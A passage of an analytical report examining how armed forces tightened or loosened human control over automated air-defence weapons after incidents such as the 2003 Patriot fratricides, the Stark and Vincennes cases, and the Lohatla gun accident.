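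The stronger claim is sometimes based on Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, from July 2003. The article describes a briefing in which the Army's lessons-learned centre recommended that crews operate Patriot manually rather than on automatic. This was advice from a staff organisation after the fighting, not an order. The one sentence the magazine quotes in support is also ambiguous: "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." The briefing discusses poor communications at length, so the centre may have used "autonomous" in the Army's sense of cut off from headquarters, and been asking for better radios.

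The magazine also reports that the crew of the battery the F-16 attacked had left it running automatically while they took cover, which would explain a worry about automatic mode.

| Measure | When | What it changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby, system still automatic | Between 23 March and 2 April 2003 | Added a human step before launch | Hawley, in some detail |
| Air Force approval for every shot | After 2 April 2003 | Moved the decision above the crew | Hawley |
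| Ban on fully automatic launcher modes | After 2 April 2003, no exact date | Would have taken the launch decision from the computer | Trench Art, which names no order |
| Advice to operate manually | July 2003 | Nothing by itself | Government Executive, from an Army briefing |

The least likely interpretation is that commanders imposed a lasting ban on Patriot's automatic mode in 2003. When the Defense Science Board finished its work in 2004, it was still urging the Pentagon to move Patriot away from fully automated operation, which it would have had little need to do if such a ban were in place.

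### What the investigators wanted changed

The Army's first reactions were mixed. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command was proud of its nine intercepts, and its chief of staff wrote in a history that critics of Patriot's lethality "should be forever silenced". The history also included proposals to put more senior officers in charge of batteries, because decisions came so fast, and to study the interference problem with Korea in mind.

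A paper from the Army's air defence school, Douglas's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), criticised the crews more directly. It lists twelve problems and the office responsible for each. One is that soldiers knew very little about the data loaded into Patriot at start-up or how those data shaped the air battle. This is directly relevant to the Tornado case, in which the missile criteria were too broad. Another is that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share reports of the anomalies they were seeing, so a crew with false tracks had no easy way to learn that others had them too. The automatic mode is not among the twelve problems listed.

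The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal to leave to crews "trained to such a limited standard". Its full report is classified, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes from it. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.)

Hawley became involved through Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre at Fort Bliss and asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. Vane wanted to know how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", a question that belongs to the wider literature on supervisory control. He also asked, more practically, how the Army had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable.

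Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. That October they told Vane that the problems began long before the war. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it. A series of Army operational tests then showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks and could confuse an aircraft with a missile. Engineers did not fully fix this in later software, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures, so crews went to Iraq believing that the system would not make this mistake. The Army had also routinely assigned inexperienced people to the key positions in the control cabin and the battalion command centre.

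The team recommended that the Army rethink what it automated and what role operators played, so that soldiers rather than the computer made the final decision to fire. It also recommended training crews to a much higher standard. Around this time, one of the Army's investigators told Hawley that the unpublished 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

The Defense Science Board separately reached much the same view. Its full report is also classified, but Hawley reproduces two of its recommendations, that Patriot should "migrate to more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" and that training should include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". In its public summary of January 2005, the board asked for a protocol with more operator oversight of "major system actions".

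The Board expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with Patriot fighting aircraft and missiles at once, and gave this as a reason for more operator control. But it also accepted that heavy missile attacks call for the largely automatic protocol it was criticising, so a war that combined aircraft with heavy missile attacks would be a reason for both. The phrase "major system actions" may be meant to resolve this conflict, with people controlling the few most important decisions and the computer doing everything between them. The summary leaves open which decisions those are.

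Outsiders disagreed about how much this would hamper operations. In 2005 SpaceNews reported that Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, thought operators could have more say in the decision to fire without adding much time to it. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hoped engineers could solve the problem by modifying Patriot, and did not want battle plans that slowed future operations. A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, took the Board's report as confirmation that the system had performed as designed, but the Board considered the design part of the problem.

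The Army told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that it was already modifying hardware, changing software and updating tactics and procedures, but gave no details. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to show a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the ministry was carrying out both recommendations. Neither took a decision away from anyone, but a pilot who had known that the IFF had failed could have followed the procedure for flying home without it.

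### The same errors in a test

The Army's main technical fix was a new software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, meant to correct many of the faults that appeared in Iraq. The Army combined the software's operational test with a change in who would decide to fire.

Until then, crews in the battery's control cabin and the battalion's small command post had decided whether to fire. The Army then tested a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's headquarters, modelled on the room where the crew of a Navy Aegis cruiser directs its weapons. If it worked, this larger team would become the "trigger-puller" for the whole battalion. Hawley reads it as a tacit admission that two people in a van could no longer manage the job. Of the post-war changes, this one most directly addressed the F/A-18 case, in which the command centre lacked a good air picture and did not clearly understand what its batteries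 would do.

The centre had to show that it gave its crew a better picture and that the crew could use it quickly enough. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, while the British board put it at about a minute. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but either leaves little time to confer.

Preparation for the test ran from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and it spent too little effort on fighting the air battle, which was the subject of the test. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Crews lost tracks, the system matched tracks wrongly, and network connections dropped out.

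The test is weak evidence against the new software or the Fire Coordination Center because, as Hawley argues, nobody can separate a system's failings from those of a badly prepared crew. Test staff made this harder by rewriting events to suit what the crew could manage. The test is much better evidence that the Army had not yet produced crews who could supervise Patriot, three years after three airmen had died. The Army Evaluation Center, which was not involved in Hawley's project, concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

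The Army moved ahead with the software anyway. Hawley describes enormous pressure to support a conditional release, which lets the Army issue equipment to units on the promise that it will be repaired later. The request for that release mostly left out the human problems.

Army procedure helps to explain why. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, including its software, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan as a condition of release, and an independent evaluator tracks its progress. There is no equivalent process for a fault in training, such as crews trusting the computer too much. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to order the commands responsible for schools and units to fix such faults. It could only inform them, and they did not have to reply.

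One attempt to repair the training did go forward, and Hawley called it "a tentative first step". His group and the air defence school used a reconfigurable simulator to try a new approach in a single Patriot battalion, the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery. They aimed to replace drills with deliberate practice and active thinking about what the screen was showing.

### What was left by 2017

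Hawley returned to the subject ten years later in *Patriot Wars*. The restriction that had survived best was the one the Air Force imposed in response to the emergency in April 2003. Nearly 14 years later, similar limits were still in place, and the Air Force still held engagement authority "for any Patriot shots".

This claim rests on one witness, though a well-placed one with no obvious reason to exaggerate. Because the word used is only "similar", the details may also have changed, including the treatment of self-defence. The Army's general doctrine leaned away from such restrictions, with a preference in its 2020 manual for delegating approval to the lowest level possible. Hawley was writing before the missile attacks of the 2020s in Ukraine and the Gulf, so the restriction had lasted through years in which US Patriot crews had seldom needed to fire.

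Some changes in attitude, oversight and training had also lasted. The Army had accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Instructors now used incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught trainees to query the computer so that they could confirm or reject its classification of a track.

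Courses and unit training were not substantially longer than before, and most of the new material was added to old curricula. The Army had not adopted the new approaches that Hawley's group and others had recommended, so the simulator trial had evidently not spread into general practice. Soldiers still left the console before they became truly proficient, because the Army's normal personnel system reassigned them. After 1991 the Army had cut both the experience of its crews and their training, and by Hawley's account it had still not fully remedied this.

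The most worrying finding is that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in Army tests of Patriot's upgraded software, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators met something they had not trained for. Hawley gives no counts, so it is unclear whether they had become rarer. But their persistence fits what the Army and the Air Force had restricted. The lasting change took the decision to fire away from the crew, while the least progress was made on the two causes of a wrong decision, a computer that mislabels a track and a crew that believes it. An Air Force officer who knows where friendly aircraft are can catch some of those errors. That officer is now the main safeguard, but needs a working data link and enough time to intervene.

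### MEADS and IBCS

The Defense Science Board had expected much of the remedy to come from the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), a joint programme with European firms that the Pentagon had recently merged with Patriot. Patriot units were to receive MEADS parts and software gradually, completing the change to MEADS around 2015. Each battery would have three radars providing 360-degree coverage, and strong links to other air defences. In 2004 FlightGlobal expected the risk of friendly fire to receive extensive attention in the programme. The Board thought the lessons of Iraq could be incorporated into MEADS, but warned that the migration would be difficult and advised maintaining Patriot well in the meantime.

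That advice turned out to be wise, because the Army never made the migration. In 2011 the Pentagon decided to finish its share of MEADS's development without buying the system, and the Army kept Patriot.

The network was the part of the plan that survived. The Army's Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System, IBCS, connects different radars and launchers so that a crew can work from a shared picture without having to depend on its own radar. It grew partly out of the response to the friendly fire of 2003. In 2007 Hawley named a future integrated battle command system, together with the Fire Coordination Center, among the new concepts for giving soldiers effective control over firing. IBCS was slow to arrive, and a battalion was still putting it through its initial operational test around 2022, according to an Army air defence publication on DVIDS, the US military's media service.

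The network mainly gives operators more information. A crew with a dead link and one radar, like the one that fired on the Tornado, could compare its track with data from other radars. A false track caused by interference at one site should look suspicious if a distant radar detects nothing there. This addresses the Board's complaint about isolated batteries, but not its complaint about how much the system does on its own. That still depends on the mode commanders choose and the approval they require.

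A shared picture can also spread a mistake. In April 2003 two batteries and a command centre exchanged reports and became more certain of a missile that did not exist. Whether operators on a larger network would do better depends a good deal on their training, and Hawley was not hopeful about that. In 2017 the programmes for Patriot's successors still left most of the serious testing until development was nearly complete, when little time or money remained for redesign.

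## Did navies tighten or loosen automatic defences after their own disasters?

The Patriot restrictions of 2003 were all imposed because missiles had been fired at the wrong target. Navies have had that problem too, but they have also lost sailors because a ship's defences did nothing. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of the crew. On 14 July 2006 a missile fired from the Lebanese coast hit the Israeli corvette Hanit and killed four. Both ships carried a Phalanx gun, which can fire without human approval, but neither gun stopped the attack.

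### A gun on standby

Iraq was fighting Iran in 1987 and regularly attacked shipping in the Gulf. The U.S. Naval Institute, which publishes a professional magazine for naval officers, counted 330 such missions in the nine months before the attack. The U.S. government leaned towards Iraq, and American crews had grown used to Iraqi jets flying past them.

Stark's crew learned of the approaching Mirage fighter from an American radar aircraft roughly an hour in advance, and had it on their own radar for the last 11 minutes. The fighter turned towards the ship at about 9.05 p.m. and fired one missile at about 9.07 and another at about 9.08. The first hit at 9.09.

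The U.S. Navy (2018) has released the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, with many passages blacked out. Together with the Naval Institute's analysis, it gives this picture of the ship's defences:

| Defence | State during the attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | On standby throughout | The operator had gone to the toilet, and nobody else changed the setting |
| Chaff launchers, which fire decoys | Armed seconds before the first impact, never fired | The officer in charge gave permission in the last two minutes |
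| Anti-aircraft missiles and main gun | Never assigned to a target | The weapons control console was unstaffed until about two minutes before impact |
| Fire-control radars | One on standby, one locked on to the jet in the final minute | The crew expected the jet to fly past |
| Audible missile alarm | Switched off | The operator found that it went off too easily |

When an officer finally went to staff the weapons console, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair and had to get up.

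Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, described the Phalanx differently. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said the crew normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at friendly aircraft flying low, and that they were switching it to automatic when the first missile struck. The inquiry contradicts his claim about the switch to automatic. It also places him in his cabin at the time, although he told reporters he was in the command centre.

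His reason for avoiding automatic mode is more credible. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that a captain who set Phalanx to automatic in those waters would have been derelict, given how many friendly aircraft flew there. But the fear of hitting friendly aircraft explains only why the gun was not in automatic. A person could still have fired it in manual, and the inquiry found that nobody had readied it even for that.

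Automatic mode might not have saved Stark. The Naval Institute thought the Phalanx gun could have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned its side to the attacker. Stark never turned, and the missiles came in near the edge of the arc the gun could cover. The gun had also been failing a self-test intermittently because of a badly connected wire. The crew had not test-fired it since 22 March, and some wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas.

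Three days earlier, the destroyer Coontz had handled a similar approach under the same rules. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards them. None of these steps required letting a computer decide whether to fire, so the main failure on Stark was probably a lack of readiness rather than the choice between manual and automatic mode.

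The rules of engagement had already stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp judged them sufficient for Stark to defend itself, but commanders modified them within four weeks to make captains readier to act. The known change loosened the limits on captains without altering Phalanx's authority to fire automatically. The Navy has withheld most of the inquiry's recommendations, so it may also have issued an unpublished order about Phalanx.

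### Hanit and the missile nobody expected

Hanit was better armed than Stark. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) lists 64 Barak anti-missile missiles, a Phalanx, decoys and jammers. The ship was cruising about ten miles off the coast during Israel's war with Hezbollah when a Chinese-designed C-802 missile struck its stern.

Press accounts of the Israeli inquiries give two reasons why the defences were off. Greenberg, in *Inquiry*, reported the day after the attack that the interception system was off because Israeli aircraft were flying in the area. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack*, senior officers said they had deactivated Barak because they did not know that Hezbollah had such a missile. (The accounts are less clear about the setting of the Phalanx.)

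The two reasons are connected, because to a commander who believes there are no enemy missiles, an active defence puts friendly pilots at risk for no benefit. That reasoning was sound but relied on a wrong estimate of the threat. Ynet's *Officers reprimanded over Hanit vessel incident* reports that the navy's commander had called the Iranian missile threat "unrealistic and imaginary".

The captain may not have known that the defences were off. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* cites a Defense News report that an electronic warfare officer had put them on standby without telling the ship's commander. If so, the commander was mistaken about the system's mode, as the Patriot tactical director apparently was in April 2003.

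*Halutz wont oust Navy officers* (Katz) reports that the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, reprimanded several officers but kept them in service, including the one who had deactivated the Barak anti-missile system. The ship's commander lost the right to hold a combat post. The published findings covered intelligence and individual failings, not a standing rule on when a crew may switch Barak off. Israel would probably keep such a rule secret. The findings' practical message was to take the missile threat seriously and keep the defences on.

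Hanit is the clearest example of the danger Hawley feared when Patriot was taken "out of the fight" in 2003, though in Hanit's case a missile did arrive.

### Vincennes, where the computer was mostly right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and climbed towards the ship. Seven minutes later Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

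Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar, computers and missile launchers. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The released version leaves its section on the ship's automated settings blank. But the computer did not fire on its own, because the captain, Will Rogers, turned a firing key and another crew member pressed a button to authorise the launch.

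One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken. The other played no part in the shootdown. It was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, much like the Patriot launchers that commanders put on standby 15 years later.

Investigators recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with what the crew had reported and remembered:

| | Recorded by the computer | Reported or remembered by the crew |
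|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to nearly 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| IFF reply | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the civilian air corridor | Off its usual line and moving to attack |

The IFF error began with an awkward console. An operator selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The area from which the console accepted replies stayed near the airfield instead of moving with the aircraft. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions, and the operator probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The report of an F-14 then spread through the control room.

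The false descent is harder to explain. A petty officer began calling out a falling altitude when the Airbus was about 15 miles away, although the sailor's own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit what they already believe. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have mixed up range and altitude. The 7,800 feet that one air controller recalled was the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit.

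The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on a readout at the same console but did not check it. He later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers was watching the large display, which could not show altitude in real time. One officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Aboard the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, crew members had identified the plane as a pilgrim flight, and their captain considered it no threat.

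The Vincennes shootdown was almost the reverse of the Tornado shootdown, because the crew believed one another over the computer. The requirement for human approval did not protect the passengers. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

An automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the plane. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew had also labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast. Whether a computer acting alone would have fired depends on the criteria someone had entered beforehand.

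Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large display, an IFF listening area that could follow the selected aircraft, and training that mixed simulated airliners with attackers. He also recommended clearer radio warnings, a stronger air defence coordinator on Vincennes and higher routes for airliners. The rules of engagement were to stay the same. Captains kept their engagement authority, and the Secretary of Defense even withdrew a private letter of censure to the air defence adviser.

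The reviewers disagreed about whether the crew's mistakes had mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because Rogers would have had to respond in much the same way to any unidentified contact flying toward the ship. If Crowe was right, a better display would not have saved Flight 655, and only different rules could have. Yet Crowe supported the display changes and accepted the recommendation to leave the rules unchanged.

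### Did Stark help to cause Vincennes?

An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes the revised rules as a direct result of the attack on Stark, and Crowe confirmed this when he reviewed the Vincennes inquiry. The new rules emphasised that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire and named the thought of it as one of the human factors.

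However, the old rules had also allowed a captain to fire first, so the revision changed the emphasis more than what captains were permitted to do. The list of warning signs that Rogers recalled, at least as released, does not mention Stark. Rogers told headquarters that he would engage at 20 miles but waited until the plane was about ten miles away. The captain of Sides, in the same waters and under the same command, saw no threat, although the Airbus was not flying straight at his ship.

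The crew of Vincennes also had other reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and the ship was already in a gun battle. Experience probably misled them too. Of the 150 radio challenges American ships in the area had issued to aircraft in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. When the crew's calls went unanswered, a warplane would have seemed much more likely than an airliner.

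The attack on the Stark probably contributed to the shootdown by making delay look like the worse mistake. It can't be said to have caused the shootdown, because a crew that wrongly believed an Iranian fighter was diving at them might well have fired under the rules of early 1987, before the attack.

### When Phalanx hit friends

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri fired chaff to decoy an Iraqi missile. By the usual account, the nearby frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired. A few rounds hit Missouri but killed no one. The chaff and the gun both worked roughly as their designers intended. Accounts of the incident generally end with the damage, so it is unclear whether the Navy changed its orders afterwards.

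More is known about what followed the accident on 4 June 1996, when the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during an exercise west of Hawaii. The plane was towing a target for Yugiri's Phalanx gun to practise on, but the gun hit the plane instead. The two aviators ejected, and Yugiri's crew rescued them.

Officials first suspected a mechanical fault. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that Japan's investigation instead blamed the destroyer's gunnery officer and captain. The usual explanation is that the gunnery officer allowed the gun to fire before the plane was clear. A person had therefore authorised firing but had little control over what the gun would engage.

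The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, puts the target 5.5 to 6 km behind the plane and the plane's speed at 340 knots, or 175 metres a second. At that speed, the target would have reached any given point 31 to 34 seconds after the plane. A gun that classifies objects by path and speed cannot easily distinguish a plane from the target it is towing, so the crew's timing was the pilots' main protection.

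The immediate response was stricter than the changes that followed Stark or Vincennes. American and Japanese officials barred the ships from using live ammunition until an investigation was complete, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). But the restriction carried little risk because this happened in an exercise, where no enemy could take advantage of it.

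A later upgrade to Phalanx brought a more lasting improvement. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that it added infrared and optical cameras, which help crews see what they are aiming at and also expanded the gun's ability to engage surface targets.

### What ten seconds cost

Navies have a practical reason to resist a rule that a person must approve every shot. An anti-ship missile can fly so low that the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. Under normal atmospheric conditions, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can detect it is about:

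4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres.

For a radar 15 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, that gives 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 km. The table shows how much warning this leaves against a missile flying just below the speed of sound and against a much faster one. The last row assumes the crew and equipment need another 15 seconds to detect, track and launch.

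| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before impact | 84 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Distance flown during a ten-second approval | 3 km | 8.5 km |
| Share of the warning used | 12% | 34% |
| Warning left after approval | 74 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Left after 15 more seconds for other steps | 59 seconds | 5 seconds |

A ship facing one slower missile can wait ten seconds for human approval, and may even have time to fire, see the result and fire again. Against the faster missile, the same approval uses most of the time the ship has to act, and any hesitation uses the rest. If three fast missiles arrive together and each needs its own ten-second approval, the approvals take up the whole warning time.

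Close-in guns have even less time. If a gun opens fire at 2 km, the slower missile covers that distance in under seven seconds and the faster one in less than two and a half. Approval that takes ten seconds would come too late, so the crew has to give it before the missile comes into range.

These figures are a rough guide. The conditions that carried signals so far on the day of the Vincennes shootdown also extended the ship's radar range, but clutter from waves can hide a missile until it is closer.

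The calculation also weakens Brindel's claim that there was no time to respond. An Exocet flies at about 600 miles an hour, or 270 metres a second, so the first one took about two and a half minutes to cover the 22.5 nautical miles to Stark. The crew had tracked the aircraft for much longer than that. If someone had prepared the weapons first, Stark could have waited ten seconds for an officer to approve a shot and still had time to fire.

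### Approving the shot in advance

Navies began automating air defence after heavy losses. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the effort to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic air attack. Aegis later came out of the same effort. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a complete weapon system "from detection to kill".

Crews can set in advance how much of that process runs without them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for manuals on ship combat systems in general, uses "doctrine" to mean the instructions crews enter to select and adjust the system's automated responses to threats. A crew might let the computer engage anything that flies low and fast towards the ship from a particular direction, and leave all other firing decisions to the captain.

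Published accounts disagree about the number and names of Aegis's modes. The modes range from a person deciding on each launch, as Rogers did, to fully automatic fire, which is reserved for anti-ship cruise missiles. This division broadly reflects how long a crew has to decide, which is usually a few minutes for an approaching aircraft and may be half a minute for a sea-skimming missile.

In automatic mode, a person still decides what to engage, but does so earlier and for a whole class of objects. An officer can spend an hour quietly choosing the criteria, with charts of the air routes at hand. These conditions are better for judgment than those in the control room of the Vincennes. But the officer approves a description without seeing the object that will match it.

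The division protects friendly aircraft only if the ship identifies them correctly. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that had been misidentified on board as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Once a jet is mistaken for a missile, the crew has only as much time to respond as it would against a real one, whether a person or the computer makes the final decision.

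## Which weapons were withdrawn or redesigned so that a person approves the target?

The restrictions on Patriot and on warships mostly changed orders, displays or settings, and left the weapons able to fire as before. An armed force can go further by withdrawing a weapon that picks its own targets, or by rebuilding it so that a person has to pick them. Such changes are expensive to make and to undo, so if failures caused them, they could be good evidence that failures lead armed forces to limit autonomy.

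A rollback is accident-driven if it follows harm done by the weapon, and precautionary if it is made beforehand because someone expects harm. Militaries also withdraw or redesign weapons because rules of engagement make them unusable, or because they cost too much for what they do. These causes overlap, since strict rules usually reflect a fear of killing the wrong people.

| Weapon | Who or what picked the target before | And after | Main reason for the change |
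|---|---|---|---|
| Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun, South Africa | The crew | The crew | Fatal accident |
| SWORDS armed robot, United States | A remote operator | A remote operator | Fear of an accident |
| Border sentry guns, South Korea | Possibly the gun | A remote operator, normally | Fear of a mistake, and bad publicity |
| Brimstone missile, Britain | The missile, inside an area the crew set | The crew, with a laser | Rules of engagement |
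| Tomahawk anti-ship missile, United States | The missile, inside a search area | Withdrawn | Poor targeting information, rules and cost |
| LOCAAS munition, United States | The munition, inside a search area | Cancelled | Unclear |
| Harpy munition, Israel | The munition, inside a search area | An operator, in the later Harop | Probably usefulness |

Only the first of these changes followed a fatal accident, and in that case no machine had been choosing targets.

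### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 South African troops were firing eight anti-aircraft guns at ground targets at the army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The guns were twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikons, each with a crew of four, and they stood in a line 20 metres apart. Four days later the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament, in a statement reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007):

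1. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, which happened from time to time. Technicians repaired it while the other guns carried on.
2. After the repair, it swung all the way to the left and pointed along the line of guns.
3. One barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 explosive shells. The burst hit the next gun and struck people at every gun beyond it, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

All the guns were in manual mode that day. In this mode, the crew aims at the target and clamps the barrels so they cannot move sideways. The alternative is electric mode, in which the barrels move freely within safety limits that a computer holds.

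Accounts of the burst differ widely. The first press report, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), describes the gun spraying hundreds of shells while an officer struggled to stop it. Lekota told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, which cannot be right either, because a barrel of this type fires roughly 550 rounds a minute, or about one shell in that time. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. One barrel would take about two seconds to fire Lekota's count of 15 to 20 shells, so his count and Engelbrecht's duration fit together best, and if both are right, nobody had time to intervene.

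### A broken pin or bad software?

People suspected the computer within days. Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on two upgrades of South Africa's air defence artillery in the 1990s, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. Staff had put up two steel poles joined by a rope to stop it swinging, and the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon warned against fully automatic control of this model. South Africa was under an arms embargo at the time and automated the guns without Oerlikon's help.

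Jim O'Halloran of *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence* thought a mechanical failure was more likely than a software glitch. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he suggested that a jammed shell went off, ignited the other ammunition and spun the turret, and said it was "not a robot gone out of control".

The army's board of inquiry also blamed a mechanical failure, but in a different part: the connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor operation had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. The same pin had failed in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. The board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence.

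The mechanical explanation is much stronger because the pins are physical evidence, and a fault in a fifth of the guns is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. The location of the break also suggests how a gun set to manual could have come under motor power, although the published summaries do not include this explanation.

A broken pin cannot be the whole explanation, because ten guns had the fault and only one killed anyone. After the board reported, Young said his information suggested that the end-stops were not in place. These are physical blocks that prevent a gun from turning outside its permitted arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power if it starts to. His claim is compatible with the board's account, because the pin could have broken even with the end-stops in place, but they would have kept the gun from pointing at its neighbours. If Young was right, the finding of no negligence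 looks lenient.

The army first halted the firing of all its 35mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a ministerial reply published by People's Assembly, a South African parliamentary monitoring site. The soldiers' union demanded that the army go further and withdraw all similar weapons, from operations as well as exercises, until independent experts had certified them, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007).

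The board recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before they were used in training again, holding training without live ammunition, redesigning the guns for safer handling, and testing them again before the army accepted them. It is unclear whether the redesign happened. Army Technology reported that the army later bought spares for the guns, so it did keep them. Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group* describes a contract to refit some of the army's 35mm guns for newer ammunition and supply modern fire control units, so the longer-term trend was towards more computing.

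The Lohatla accident was a safety failure that led to a temporary withdrawal. Soldiers had chosen the targets and aimed the guns by hand, so the army had no automated targeting decision to return to a person. The accident still often appears in lists of killings by robot weapons.

### SWORDS, a robot the Army would not let move

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun, which a soldier drove and fired from a remote terminal. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported that officials had stressed from the start that the robots were not autonomous killers.

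Senior Army leaders were still uneasy about safety, and the robots ended up in fixed positions. Robert Quinn, a vice president at their manufacturer, Foster-Miller, complained to the industry magazine National Defense that the Army might as well have put the gun on a tripod.

In April 2008 a story spread that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq because one had moved its gun without a command. It came from a conference remark by Kevin Fahey, an Army programme executive, that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Popular Mechanics, which had published the story, then issued a clarification, reproduced on the blog opswarfare (2008). Fahey had been answering an audience question and gave no dates, so the gun could have moved before or after the robots went to Iraq.

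Foster-Miller denied the withdrawal but acknowledged that robots had moved without a command three times, according to Gizmodo's *Combat robots not being withdrawn from Iraq, says company*. The causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let one robot slide backwards down a hill. None of these accounts mentions an injury.

The restriction on the SWORDS robot was precautionary, and malfunctions probably helped prompt it. It took away the robot's mobility, which was the main reason to have a robot. By the spring of 2008, SWORDS had apparently never fired at an enemy.

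Despite that caution, American forces automated later guns much further. The Marine Corps has chosen a robotic machine gun called Bullfrog to defend against drones, according to TechSpot. Its software detects, identifies and tracks a target, which a SWORDS operator had to do, and then presents the target to an operator for approval.

### Did the Korean sentry guns ever fire by themselves?

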